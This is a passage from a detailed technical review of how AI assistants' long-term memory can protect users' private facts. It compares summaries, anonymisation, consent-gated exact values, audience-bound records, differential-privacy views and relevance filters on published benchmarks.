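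On LongMemEval, where each history had at most six conversations, retrieving more summaries didn't increase extraction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of records no longer matters for privacy once the system stores summaries. But on LoCoMo, where histories had 19 to 32 conversations, extraction from key facts rose from 0.20 to 0.34 as the system retrieved more records.

### Would a diagnosis disappear too?

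The codes were meaningless and appeared in messages that no question depended on, so a summariser could drop them all without losing a correct answer. The five points of lost accuracy came from other details that disappeared along with them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when a fact the assistant needs is removed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random codes are unrealistic and that real deletion requests concern meaningful facts, which an assistant can reveal in different words.

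Their appendix suggests that such facts mostly survive. It separates facts that an answer can paraphrase from those it must give exactly. When the system stored key facts, Gemma's recall of the first kind barely changed, from about 0.44 to 0.43. Its recall of exact values fell from 0.40 to 0.37, a relative loss of about 8%, while extraction of the planted codes fell by 60%. The summariser has no access to later questions, so if it kept most of the facts needed to answer these, it would probably keep Nadia's prescription and salary as well.

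Key-fact summaries are weak protection even for passwords, which most resemble the codes. The summaries still revealed nearly three in ten codes, although each code came with the word "private". Running a password detector before the system writes the summary is safer.

The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. It is at most two points by the stricter check mentioned earlier, but all three models lost 11 or 12 points by the lenient similarity measure on a matched set of 100 histories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of questions in that subset, but the mix they report is close to that of the full LongMemEval. They also used a version of LongMemEval that contains only the relevant conversations, which makes searching easy. The 22-point loss that An found comes from the version with full histories, which are closer to what an assistant accumulates over months of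 use.

If summarizing doesn't remove sensitive facts, a developer can tell the model to leave them out. Mozilla's source code contains a memory-writing prompt that excludes medical, financial, political and religious information, among other things. Mem0's documentation shows how developers can set their own rules. In its example, a health app keeps symptoms and medications but excludes personal identifiers and financial data.

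With such a prompt, the summariser has to detect personal facts itself, and it can make the same mistakes as a dedicated detector. Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, tested six models on texts that included medical and legal documents, using prompts and extra training to protect privacy. The models frequently left identifying details in their summaries, and people who wrote summaries for the same purpose did significantly better. Those models are now old, but a developer would still need to test a current one before relying on instructions to keep personal facts out of its summaries.

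### Anonymising the summary or changing the answer

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested summaries that contained ordinary personal facts. They created 300 simulated users from US Census Bureau survey records, each with 24 attributes, such as income, citizenship, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each user in 80 conversations about everyday requests. After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary and stored it. The assistant read all the earlier summaries during the next conversation.

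The same model later tried to infer the 24 attributes from the summaries alone. Leakage is the share it got right, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. Claude also rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, defined as consistency with what the user had said in earlier conversations.

Kaneko and colleagues compared several protections. One was to have a language model anonymise each summary before storage by working out which attributes the text revealed and rewriting it to remove the clues. Another was to leave the summaries unchanged and instruct the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the attributes unless the user raised them in the current conversation. The results below are averages for two assistants, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

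| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Answers that mention an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant never reads the summaries | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Unprotected memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Anonymised user messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

Anonymising the summaries removed 77% of memory's benefit to coherence, while the instruction removed 23%. Leakage was only two points lower with anonymised summaries. Anonymising the user's messages before the assistant saw them lowered leakage further but left coherence almost as poor as without memory.

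An instruction about the assistant's answers changes what a store reveals because the assistant's remarks prompt users to say more. If Nadia's assistant remembers that she takes a blood thinner and asks whether she still does, she may reply that she takes 5 mg twice a day, and the next summary will include the dose. Kaneko and colleagues tested this by editing the assistant's answers for ten conversations to remove every mention of certain attributes. Users then revealed for the first time the exact value of 37 in every 1,000 of those attributes, compared with 58 in every 1,000 attributes left alone. That reduction was about twice what the effect on the user's next message would predict. Some summaries also recorded the assistant's own guesses about the user, despite an instruction to leave them out.

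The instruction does little about facts that users volunteer. Lin and colleagues point out that it affects what reaches memory by changing later conversations, while anonymisation changes the stored text directly. If Nadia mentions apixaban in her first message, the unedited summary can still include it, and anyone who obtains the store can read it.

The anonymised summaries may have contained fewer than half of each user's attributes, despite the 51% leakage, because a model can often guess the most common value correctly, for example that someone has health insurance. But an intruder could use a better model. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred 64% of the attributes from Qwen's unprotected summaries and 67% from DeepSeek's, and the instruction lowered these figures to 56% and 60%. Kaneko and colleagues report no such test for anonymised summaries, so a stronger model might recover more than 51% of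 the attributes from them.

Their quality ratings also can't replace a test of question answering. The helpfulness rating covers only the current conversation, so telling Nadia that ibuprofen is fine could score well if she hadn't mentioned apixaban that day. The coherence rating might reflect the mistake, but it doesn't measure how many answers are correct. The instruction's list of attributes doesn't include medication. If it did, the assistant couldn't tailor its advice to her blood thinner until she mentioned it again.

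## Storing exact values separately and releasing them with consent

An assistant can keep a vague copy and an exact copy of a private fact. It searches the vague copy freely and opens the exact copy only when a task needs it and the user agrees. Wang and colleagues built SP-Mem, a system that works this way, and tested it on the 5,400 queries in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*.

### How SP-Mem stores and releases a value

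A language model extracts facts from each message as plain sentences ("Nadia takes apixaban") and as relations between two things (Nadia, takes, apixaban). SP-Mem searches the sentences and relations for 37 types of private detail and masks each one by a rule for its type. Names and email addresses become aliases. Card, phone and passport numbers keep only their last four digits. Ages, incomes and balances become bands, so a monthly income of 8,500 becomes "upper middle income". A language model rewrites most other details in broader terms, so "nurse" becomes "healthcare professional" and a street address becomes a city and state.

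The masked records go into a searchable store and the exact values into a protected one. A separate layer holds the keys that link them. Nadia's five facts would look roughly like this (the wording of the vague copies is a guess):

| Fact | Searchable copy | Protected copy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes apixaban, 5 mg twice a day | "Takes an anticoagulant", or just "takes medication" | Drug and dose |
| Earns $64,000 a year | "Middle income" | $64,000 |
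| Lives at 14 Alder Street | Her town | 14 Alder Street |
| Has a court date on 12 March | Unchanged | None |
| Likes vegetarian food | Unchanged | None |

The court date stays readable because none of the 37 types covers legal matters. None covers passwords, religion or politics either.

Suppose Nadia asks for help with her dentist's new-patient form. Before any search, a query analyser (another call to a language model) lists the information the task requires, in this case her name, address and current treatments. All three are private, so the assistant asks for permission. The system then searches the masked records. If Nadia has agreed, it follows the keys and puts the exact values into the records it found, but only those the form requires. Her salary still appears only as a band, even if the search returns it.

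If Nadia refuses, the reader works from the masked records. Its instructions are to use only what the records contain and to point out gaps that matter, so she should get a partly completed form and a note that the drug and dose are missing. SP-Mem stores one decision per request, so she can't release her address while withholding her prescription.

Unlike restoration on the user's device, this puts the value back before the reader writes its answer. A reader that receives "apixaban" can work out that ibuprofen is risky. But the analyser may never ask for the value, because its instructions are to drop anything that is only nice to have and not to infer private details that the request doesn't explicitly require, and "Can I take ibuprofen?" doesn't mention other drugs. The answer would then depend on the vague copy, which is enough for a warning if it contains "anticoagulant" but not if it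 contains only "medication". In one of the published examples, an allergy to penicillin becomes "medication allergy", which isn't specific enough for the reader to warn against amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

None of this hides facts from the provider. In the test, GPT-5.2-Chat wrote all the memories from the original conversations.

### Detection, permission requests and exposure

The test covered 100 synthetic users in finance, medicine, education and mental health support, each with 21 past conversations and 54 queries. Half the queries needed only preferences. The other half needed private details and were divided into four types by whether they also needed preferences and whether the user consented. Wang and colleagues used four models in turn as the reader (GPT-5.2-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B). They compared SP-Mem with three other memory systems (Mem0, Zep and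 MemOS) and with a reader that had the user's full history in its prompt.

SP-Mem found 99.2% of the private details when it wrote memories, and 96.5% of the details it flagged were private. Its recall is higher than any detector's on MemPrivacy-Bench, but the two tests aren't comparable because SP-Mem had to find 37 known types of detail in synthetic conversations, and many of the values followed fixed formats, such as sixteen digits for a card. If misses fell at random and each type came up once per user, about one user in four would still have at least one exact value in the searchable store.

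The assistant asked permission only for tasks that needed private details, giving a precision of 1.00. Recall ranged from 0.84 with GPT-5.2-Chat to 0.92, so the assistant failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have. A missed request exposes nothing, but it leaves the user without an answer. Nadia, for example, would get her form back with blanks and no chance to approve filling them. These figures measure the query analyser more than the divided store, because all the memory systems were tested with the same analysis and consent steps.

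When a query needed only preferences, 0.33% of SP-Mem's answers contained an exact private value, compared with 16.00% for the reader with the full history. When the user had refused consent, SP-Mem's rate was 1.12% for queries that needed only private details and 1.21% for those that also needed preferences. A program counted exact matches with the user's private values, so an answer that mentioned Nadia's town or her "anticoagulant treatment" would not count as a leak, even though her landlord has no need to know about the treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generalised details may still identify someone and that an attacker may piece together more over several turns.

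### What a win-tie rate hides

For answer quality, GPT-4.1 compared SP-Mem's answer with a rival's and chose the better one or declared a tie. The score is

win-tie rate = (wins + ties) / comparisons.

If SP-Mem won 20 of 100 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 35, its win-tie rate would be 65%, even though the rival won more often and would have a win-tie rate of 80%. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and a disagreement between its two verdicts counted as a tie, which raises SP-Mem's rate further. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give SP-Mem a win-tie rate of 100%. The reliable figure is the share of comparisons that the rival won both times, which is 100% minus SP-Mem's win-tie rate.

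On tasks where the assistant was free to do what the query needed, SP-Mem matched or beat the full history at completing the task in 65.35% of comparisons with GPT-5.2-Chat and 45.09% with Qwen3-14B (its win-tie rate). The full history won the rest. Half of those tasks needed only preferences, not the protected store. The table shows the two halves separately, using averages calculated from the published results for each domain.

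| Reader | Preferences only | Private details needed, consent given | Private details needed, consent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 75% | 56% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 61% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 67% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49% | 41% | 87% |

The middle column is the fairest test of storing values separately, because the user has consented and the exact values are available. The full history beat SP-Mem outright in 44% of these comparisons with GPT-5.2-Chat and 59% with Qwen3-14B. The history had the advantage of being short, at about 8,500 tokens per user, and SP-Mem might do better against one as long as those in LongMemEval.

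SP-Mem did best when the user refused consent. Wang and colleagues credit the masked records, which still give the reader some usable information. That may be right, but the judge's instructions don't mention consent, so it's hard to tell what was wrong with the other answers. The paper doesn't compare SP-Mem's own answers with and without the user's permission, which would be more useful to Nadia because it would measure how much worse her answers get when she refuses.

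SP-Mem's win-tie rates on the unrestricted tasks were much higher against Mem0, Zep and MemOS, from 77% to 96%. These rates don't isolate the effect of masking, because the products also extract and search for facts differently. With GPT-5.2-Chat, SP-Mem scored between 88% and 91% against Mem0 even on queries that needed only preferences. Masking private values is unlikely to have helped much there, so most of SP-Mem's lead probably comes from the rest of its design. Comparing SP-Mem with a copy that keeps the exact values in the searchable store would isolate the effect of masking, but the authors removed only the plain sentences and the relations for comparison, one at a time.

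### What it costs to ask

SP-Mem used 26% to 31% as many tokens as the full history, while the other three memory systems used 21% to 27%. With the same reader, SP-Mem used 13% to 30% more tokens than the other systems. The protected store also creates a security risk because it gathers every exact value in one place, sorted by type, so an attacker who reached it would not need to search through conversations. The paper reports no attack on either store.

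The biggest drawback may be the attention this requires from the user. Half the benchmark's queries needed private details, so even allowing for the requests it missed, the assistant would ask for permission on more than 40% of all queries. Everyday use would probably involve fewer requests. Still, consent protects people only if they think before they agree, and studies of permission requests from AI agents suggest they may not.

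Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people which data a future assistant could share for tasks such as booking travel. When the assistant presented unneeded data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much. SP-Mem's requests also present data as necessary, because the analyser has already decided what the task requires. Participants also withheld data that tasks often depend on, refusing passport details in 54.0% of requests. In SP-Mem, that refusal would leave the reader with four digits. A model trained on participants' earlier choices predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Using it could avoid many requests, but it would get about one in seven decisions wrong.

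Another way to ask people for consent less often is to let them set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked about every action, a second was asked only about actions that a model selected, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action. The group that set rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the group asked about every action.

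The reason is that 81% of the rules were "ask", and people then said yes. Of the 23 participants who had chosen "ask" for private information, 17 let the agent read their private messages, which the task didn't require. This figure overstates the difference somewhat, because it leaves out the most cautious people, who had chosen "never" and saw no request. With them included, the agent read the messages of 19 of the 35 rule-writers, compared with 12 of the 34 people who approved each action. No real messages were at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other groups. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a consent step makes a system safer.

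Narrower permissions may work better. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, offered 16 people choices such as allowing file searches only within one folder. Participants gave lasting permission 3.5 times as often when it was limited in this way as when it covered a whole tool, and 15 of the 16 preferred the narrower version. For memory, the equivalent might be "always give my dentist my prescriptions". The assistant would then not need to ask Nadia at her next appointment, and the permission would not release anything to her landlord. These agent studies concern permission to use tools and data in general, and none tests consent to use an assistant's memories while also measuring answer quality.

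### Deciding before the fact is stored

Users can also give or refuse consent when an assistant saves something. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these into 15 categories, including some that SP-Mem's list lacks, such as legal proceedings, loneliness and a poor opinion of oneself. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose categories once and then keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current chat.

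Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page. With the ordinary page, only three found the settings for managing memories, and seven simply told the assistant to forget. The participants rated FENCE as more usable, more trustworthy and easier to understand. Mental effort was also lower with FENCE, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of later answers, but blocking whole conversations is likely to make them worse. If Nadia mentions apixaban while asking for a week of vegetarian dinners, the assistant also forgets that she wanted vegetarian food. One participant objected to this because a long chat can hold months of unrelated material. Detection errors also make answers worse. In a separate test, FENCE's local model found 82% of the correct category labels, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong.

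People disagree about how much control they want. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one person wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another cared more about being able to correct stored memories. A participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) expected controls over what carries across sessions to be overwhelming. Another said more control might make them willing to reveal more. If so, a consent step could improve answers by giving the assistant more to remember.

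### Binding a record to its audience

When an assistant talks to several people, it can take permission from who was there when it learned a fact. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, attaches to each record the set of people present at the time. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is a record's authorised audience, the reader receives the record only if

V ⊆ A,

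meaning that everyone now present belongs to that audience. Suppose Nadia mentions her prescription in a group chat with her sister and her assistant. The assistant can use it later in a chat with the sister alone, but not once the landlord joins. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public records. A summary that draws on several conversations gets only the people common to all of them, unless the system keeps a separate summary for each audience.

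Nadia can extend one record to one further audience, such as herself and her dentist. The system checks each audience separately, so it would still leave the prescription out of a chat with both the dentist and the sister, even though each of them knows about it. In an earlier paper, *Authorization Before Context* (2026), Liu accepts this overblocking so that the system never has to guess who knows what.

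Across 10,000 synthetic histories, the two versions of this system assembled 200,000 prompts, none of which contained a forbidden record. An ordinary search put at least one into 82% of its prompts. The rule itself excludes forbidden records if the system identifies people correctly, so the retrieval results are more informative. Among the top five records, the audience-bound systems found 97.2% of the evidence that people were entitled to see. The ordinary search found 67.4%, because similar facts about other people took up places in its results. This is a rare case of a protection improving retrieval, but the improvement depends on a store full of similar facts about different people. Liu found no difference on LongMemEval and LoCoMo.

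The rule also depends only on who is in the conversation. When Nadia is alone with her assistant and asks it to draft a message to her landlord, every record is available, and the rule doesn't stop the assistant from mentioning apixaban in the draft.

Other designs attach permissions to owners or roles. *AIM* (2026) removes private records from the search for everyone but their owner. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that many people share, such as one in a hospital, where access depends on each person's job and relationship to the patient. With GPT-5.4 in the medical setting, adding the access rules to the search cut improper disclosures from 25.0% to 10.9% of the relevant tests, but it also cut the share of legitimate questions answered properly from 64.8% to 37.1%. An assistant given the whole history had an improper disclosure rate of 10.4% and answered 91.4% of legitimate questions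 properly, though it used far more tokens. In one example with a weaker model, a pharmacist entitled to see a patient's current medications asked for the list, and the assistant that searched with the access rules replied that the pharmacist had no access to it.

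## Limiting which memories reach the model for each question

Liu's audience rule depends only on who is present. A filter at read time can also use the question. It could pass Nadia's prescription to the model when she asks about ibuprofen and withhold it when she writes to her landlord, without changing the store.

A filter like this has to evaluate combinations of records as well as each record alone, because several harmless records can together reveal a secret.

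### Secrets spread over several conversations

The 288 tasks that Yang and colleagues used to compare an assistant with and without its history form a benchmark called MemJoin, which tests for this problem. They illustrate it with a user who has an appointment:

- In one conversation, the user asks the assistant to note the date.
- In another, the user mentions the programme code used to book it.
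- In a third, the user comes across a public directory entry, which explains that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic.

The user later asks for a packing list for the next appointment. The list doesn't need to mention counselling, but an assistant with all three records can work out who is attending what, where and when, and may include those details at the top of the page. Checking each message as it arrives can't prevent this.

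The test cases are synthetic and follow the same pattern over four or five conversations. In one, the records together show that the user is repaying rent arrears through a neighbourhood centre, and the user then asks for help writing to a letting desk to change a payment date. Three language models checked every case. None could connect the user to the sensitive service from any single conversation, and at least two had to recover the whole secret from the full history.

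Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems, each returning at most five records per task. The main model used to answer from these records was Qwen3.5-9B, which was told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

The reader disclosed 22.9% of the secrets with the full history and between 5.9% and 13.9% with the memory systems. Some of that reduction comes from fetching fewer records. When the reader received everything in the store instead of five records, average disclosure across the six systems rose from 9.7% to 13.7%, and average task completion rose from 15.9% to 17.2%. Ordinary search therefore gives mild protection and slightly lowers task completion, but the protection is unreliable. With A-Mem, the system of linked notes, the reader disclosed 40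 secrets, including 15 it had not disclosed with the full history. Larger readers didn't prevent disclosure either. Yang and colleagues tried seven readers, with up to 31 billion parameters, and each disclosed some secrets with every memory system.

### Masking values, cutting links or sending one record

Yang and colleagues then changed what the reader received from two of the systems, A-Mem and MemGPT, which keeps memories in several tiers. (They also tried a privacy instruction and a filter on finished answers, neither of which changes the records.)

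The first change masked personal values. A model replaced names, organisations and places with numbered placeholders, made dates vaguer and kept only the last few characters of identifiers. The original values were not restored afterwards. The second change left most values readable but removed the clues that connect records, so if two records shared a name or the beginning of a code, each mention got a different label. The third change passed on only the top search result.

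| What the reader received | Secrets disclosed | Tasks completed | Answers refusing all or part | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, up to five records | 13.9% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 1.83 |
| A-Mem, values masked | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% | 1.08 |
| A-Mem, links removed | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% | 1.67 |
| A-Mem, one record | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
| MemGPT, up to five records | 11.1% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 1.75 |
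| MemGPT, values masked | 0% | 7.0% | 33.9% | 0.99 |
| MemGPT, links removed | 1.4% | 20.6% | 18.5% | 1.65 |
| MemGPT, one record | 0% | 16.0% | 11.6% | 1.60 |
| No history | 0% | 12.8% | 53.1% | 0.94 |

Masking values stopped every disclosure, but the reader then completed fewer tasks than it did with no history. With A-Mem, it completed 15 tasks with masked records and 37 with no history. By the formula for the share of memory's benefit lost, that is about 200%. Yang and colleagues don't explain why masked records were worse than no history. Perhaps the reader copied placeholders and vague dates into messages that needed real details, whereas without records it wrote generic but complete messages. The helpfulness results are less extreme, with masked records scoring slightly higher than no history.

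Removing links worked much better, cutting disclosure by more than half with A-Mem and by almost 90% with MemGPT, while completion barely changed. It also removed some of the secret's details by accident, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date were all still readable, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. The reader still had every detail of the secret but was less likely to connect them to the user. The reader also refused about twice as often, and its answers became less helpful, presumably because some tasks needed the same connections.

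This approach suits MemJoin, whose secrets depend on shared names and codes that a fixed rule can find. It would do little to protect the three requests that suggest Nadia is pregnant, because the alcohol-free cocktails, the cheeses and the cot have no name or code in common. The reader can connect them because they are all in a store the reader knows is Nadia's.

The zero for a single record is close to guaranteed because Yang and colleagues built the cases so that no single conversation reveals the secret. If a memory system merges several conversations into one record, that record could reveal it, but they didn't test the treatment on such a system.

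How much the single record reduces memory's benefit depends heavily on the measure. With A-Mem, it removed 95% of the benefit to task completion but only 27% of the benefit to helpfulness. The gap can be this wide because completion was so low to begin with. Memory helped the reader complete only 21 more tasks with A-Mem and 15 more with MemGPT, so a difference of a few tasks changes the percentage greatly. For instance, the small change in completion after removing links from A-Mem amounts to three tasks.

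The completion figures also combine two kinds of task. In 84 of the 288 tasks, an answer counted as complete only if it left out unrelated personal details, so a privacy measure could raise the score. The other 204 tasks were judged only on whether the answer included the required content. On these, the reader completed 17% to 18% with the unaltered records from the two systems, at most 3.9% with masked values, and at most 9.3% with one record.

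### Adding chance to the choice of memories

Sending one record at a time limits what a single answer can reveal, but an observer who sees many answers can still infer a fact by combining them. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *DP-MemView*, describe a meal-planning app that asks a user's assistant for advice. The app can't read the memory store or ask about diabetes, but if the assistant keeps recommending meals that don't raise blood sugar much, the app can guess that the user has diabetes.

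In their system, the reader never receives the records. It receives a view, which is a prepared instruction about how to answer, such as to give advice suitable for someone watching their blood sugar. The views come from a fixed public list, the same whatever the store contains, and the list includes a generic view for each subject. A trusted component reads the relevant records and gives each view a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the question and the user. It then picks a view at random, with better-fitting views more likely:

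chance of picking view v ∝ exp(ε × u(v) / 2Δ).

Here u(v) is the view's score, and Δ is the most that the protected records could change any score. ε controls how strongly the scores affect which view is chosen. When ε is close to zero, every view is almost equally likely.

Because of this randomness, one careful meal suggestion proves little. The assistant might have made it to someone without diabetes. Differential privacy turns that idea into a guarantee. Let M be Nadia's store if she had diabetes, and M′ the same store with neutral text in place of every record that suggests it. For any set O of conversations that the app might see, the system must satisfy

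Pr[O | M] ≤ e^B × Pr[O | M′],

and the same must hold with M and M′ swapped. In words, whatever the app sees must be almost as likely if Nadia doesn't have diabetes as if she does. B is the privacy budget, and it sets how loosely to read "almost".

The guarantee limits how much the app can learn from a conversation, whatever information it already had. The conversation can multiply or divide the app's estimated odds that Nadia has diabetes by at most e^B, where B is the budget. Kim and colleagues mainly used a budget of 2, which allows a factor of about 7.4. If the app initially estimated a 10% chance, the answers could raise that to 45% at most. A budget of 8, the largest they tried, guarantees almost no protection in this case, because the estimate could rise to 99.7%.

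Each random pick uses ε of the budget. In the main version of the system, ε was two-thirds, so three picks used up a budget of 2. After that, any question that required the same records got the generic view. The amount used depends on which records the component reads, not on the purpose of the app's question, so an innocent question about lunch uses as much as a probing one. Reading a record that hints at both diabetes and debt uses some of both budgets. A second version of the system divides the budget in advance over the expected number of questions. For eight questions, each gets an ε of 0.25, and the assistant stays somewhat personal throughout but with more randomness in every answer.

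### Whether noisy views stay useful

Kim and colleagues tested this on 320 pairs of synthetic stores. The stores in each pair differed only in a few records that suggested type 2 diabetes, pregnancy, serious debt or job loss. An app asked the assistant the same 16 questions with each store. A trained classifier, the auditor, then predicted from the answers which store the assistant had used. Its success is measured by AUC, the probability that it rates a conversation with someone who has the condition as more suspicious than one with someone who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

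A language model scored two aspects of the answers from 0 to 1. Needed personalisation is how well the assistant adapted its advice for users with the condition. Unsupported personalisation is the extent to which it gave the same sort of advice to users without the condition. The results below use Qwen2.5-7B as the reader and a budget of 2.

| What the reader received | Auditor's AUC | Needed personalisation | Unsupported personalisation |
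|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view, no memory | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| Original records | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| Only records the type of task might need | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.129 |
| Typed masks, without restoration | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.109 |
| Noisy views | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |
| Best-fitting view every time | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |

Choosing records by task gave almost no protection. A meal planner has a good reason to receive records about diet, and those records reveal diabetes. Typed masks hid the condition completely, partly because the records to mask had already been identified for the interface. But they delivered less of the needed personalisation than the generic view did, so masked memory again performed worse than no memory.

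Noisy views reduced the auditor to guessing and kept nearly as much needed personalisation as the original records, but the last column gives reason to doubt this apparent advantage. Compared with the generic view, noisy views raised needed personalisation by 0.080 and unsupported personalisation by 0.075. The assistant gave more diabetes-friendly advice to people with diabetes, but the increase was about as large for people without it. The version that plans ahead showed the same pattern, with increases of 0.133 and 0.131.

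Some of this is unavoidable, because if nobody can tell from the answers whether a user has diabetes, the answers can't differ much between users who do and users who don't. If two views suit the question equally well and Nadia's records fully support only one, then under the formula, the system picks that one 58% of the time with the main test's settings. Always picking the best-fitting view gave the highest level of needed personalisation and very little unsupported personalisation, but it raised the auditor's AUC to 0.754.

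So the method suits advice that does no harm when it is wrong, such as a low-sugar recipe for someone who didn't need one. It would be a bad way to decide whether to warn Nadia about ibuprofen. When Nadia asks her own assistant, it can use her prescription record directly because there is no outside app to hide the prescription from.

The auditor did slightly better on 80 more pairs that Kim and colleagues built from public dialogue and medical text. Its AUC was 0.562 for noisy views, still well below the 0.751 for records chosen by task.

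### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the whole exchange with the app, even if the app chooses each question after studying the earlier answers. But it has demanding requirements, including that someone list in advance every record that might suggest the protected condition. If the list for pregnancy leaves out the cheeses, the guarantee doesn't cover what they reveal.

The system also can't use an ordinary search by meaning to choose which records to read, because the results depend on what the records contain and can leak information before the noise is added. Kim and colleagues instead fix the choice of records by subject. They note that a content-based search would need its own privacy protection and would use up part of the privacy budget. Nearly all the memory systems described so far search by meaning.

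Protection also weakens when a fact is spread over several records. Lin and colleagues explain that if each record has a guarantee of ε, a fact that affects k records generally has a guarantee of only kε. If four records mention Nadia's prescription, a guarantee of 0.5 for each record gives the prescription a weaker guarantee of 2. Kim and colleagues avoid this by protecting the whole group of records at once, provided the group includes every record the fact affects.

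Lin and colleagues also point out that reusing a released result uses no more of the privacy budget, but going back to the private records requires a new accounting. The budget in *DP-MemView* applies to one interaction. If the app came back the next day and got a new budget of 2, the two days together could multiply its odds by up to 55. A lasting guarantee would need one budget for all interactions, and once that ran out, the assistant would give this app only generic advice on the subject. The method also doesn't protect Nadia from whoever runs the trusted component, because that component reads the records in full.

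### Leaving out irrelevant memories

An assistant can usually keep Nadia's court date out of a dinner suggestion by not passing that record to the model, without needing a mathematical guarantee. There is also good evidence that irrelevant memories make answers worse.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants bring up personal facts when they shouldn't, using 1,700 questions written for users from the LoCoMo conversations. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61% compared with the same model without it. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because an assistant without memory can't bring up the user's hobbies. But memory also affected accuracy. When a question contained a false claim related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the claim fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with the four memory systems tested.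 Hu and colleagues found that these systems fetched records even for unrelated questions, and that the models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

Sensitive memories may be more disruptive than ordinary ones. In one test of restraint, *PersonaMem-v3* found that adding 40 sensitive posts to a user's history lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5. Adding ordinary posts changed the scores by less than one point. On a related task, Gemini revealed private information in 36.6% of cases when given the long history and 6.5% when given a compact text memory.

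It is hard to decide which memories are irrelevant to a question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on users with about ten memories each. It measured leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life improperly affects an answer about another, and how often the assistant failed to make full use of a helpful memory. The first filter passed on only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. The second used a language model to choose which memories to pass on.

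Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, used the same questions to compare a similarity filter with a gentler method, which gave the answering model all the memories but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and housing. In the most successful version, the sorting model could add its own heading when none of the eleven standard ones fitted. The table gives averages across the models in each test.

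| Change | Tested by | Leakage | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of 0.6 | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| A model chooses | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |
| Minimum similarity of 0.5 | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 24% | 23% → 71% |
| Flexible headings, nothing removed | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% → 47% | 23% → 21% |

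A strict similarity filter stops leakage by removing nearly everything. This is particularly damaging on this benchmark because 65 of the 100 questions about helpful memories need several facts, and missing one counts as a failure. Similarity is also a poor guide to relevance. "Can I take ibuprofen?" may not closely resemble "Nadia takes apixaban", though a safe answer depends on that fact. Irrelevant records can also score as similar. Hu and colleagues wrote questions that sounded as if they concerned the user's interests but didn't, and the memory systems returned records that closely matched the wording and only misled the reader.

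Hannoon and colleagues also tried a lighter filter, with a minimum similarity of 0.25. Averages calculated from their results show that failures to use helpful memories fell by three to seven points under three of their prompts, so dropping the least related memories made it easier for the models to use the rest. But leakage rose by two to five points, perhaps because the remaining memories stood out more.

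Having a model choose the memories is a more sensible compromise than setting a high threshold. It cut leakage by more than a third but raised the failure rate by eight points.

Headings were the only change in the table that improved both measures. Leakage fell in all seven models that Hannoon and colleagues tested, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The improvement in using helpful memories is less certain, because it amounts to about 18 answers out of 700 and the version limited to the eleven standard headings made this measure slightly worse.

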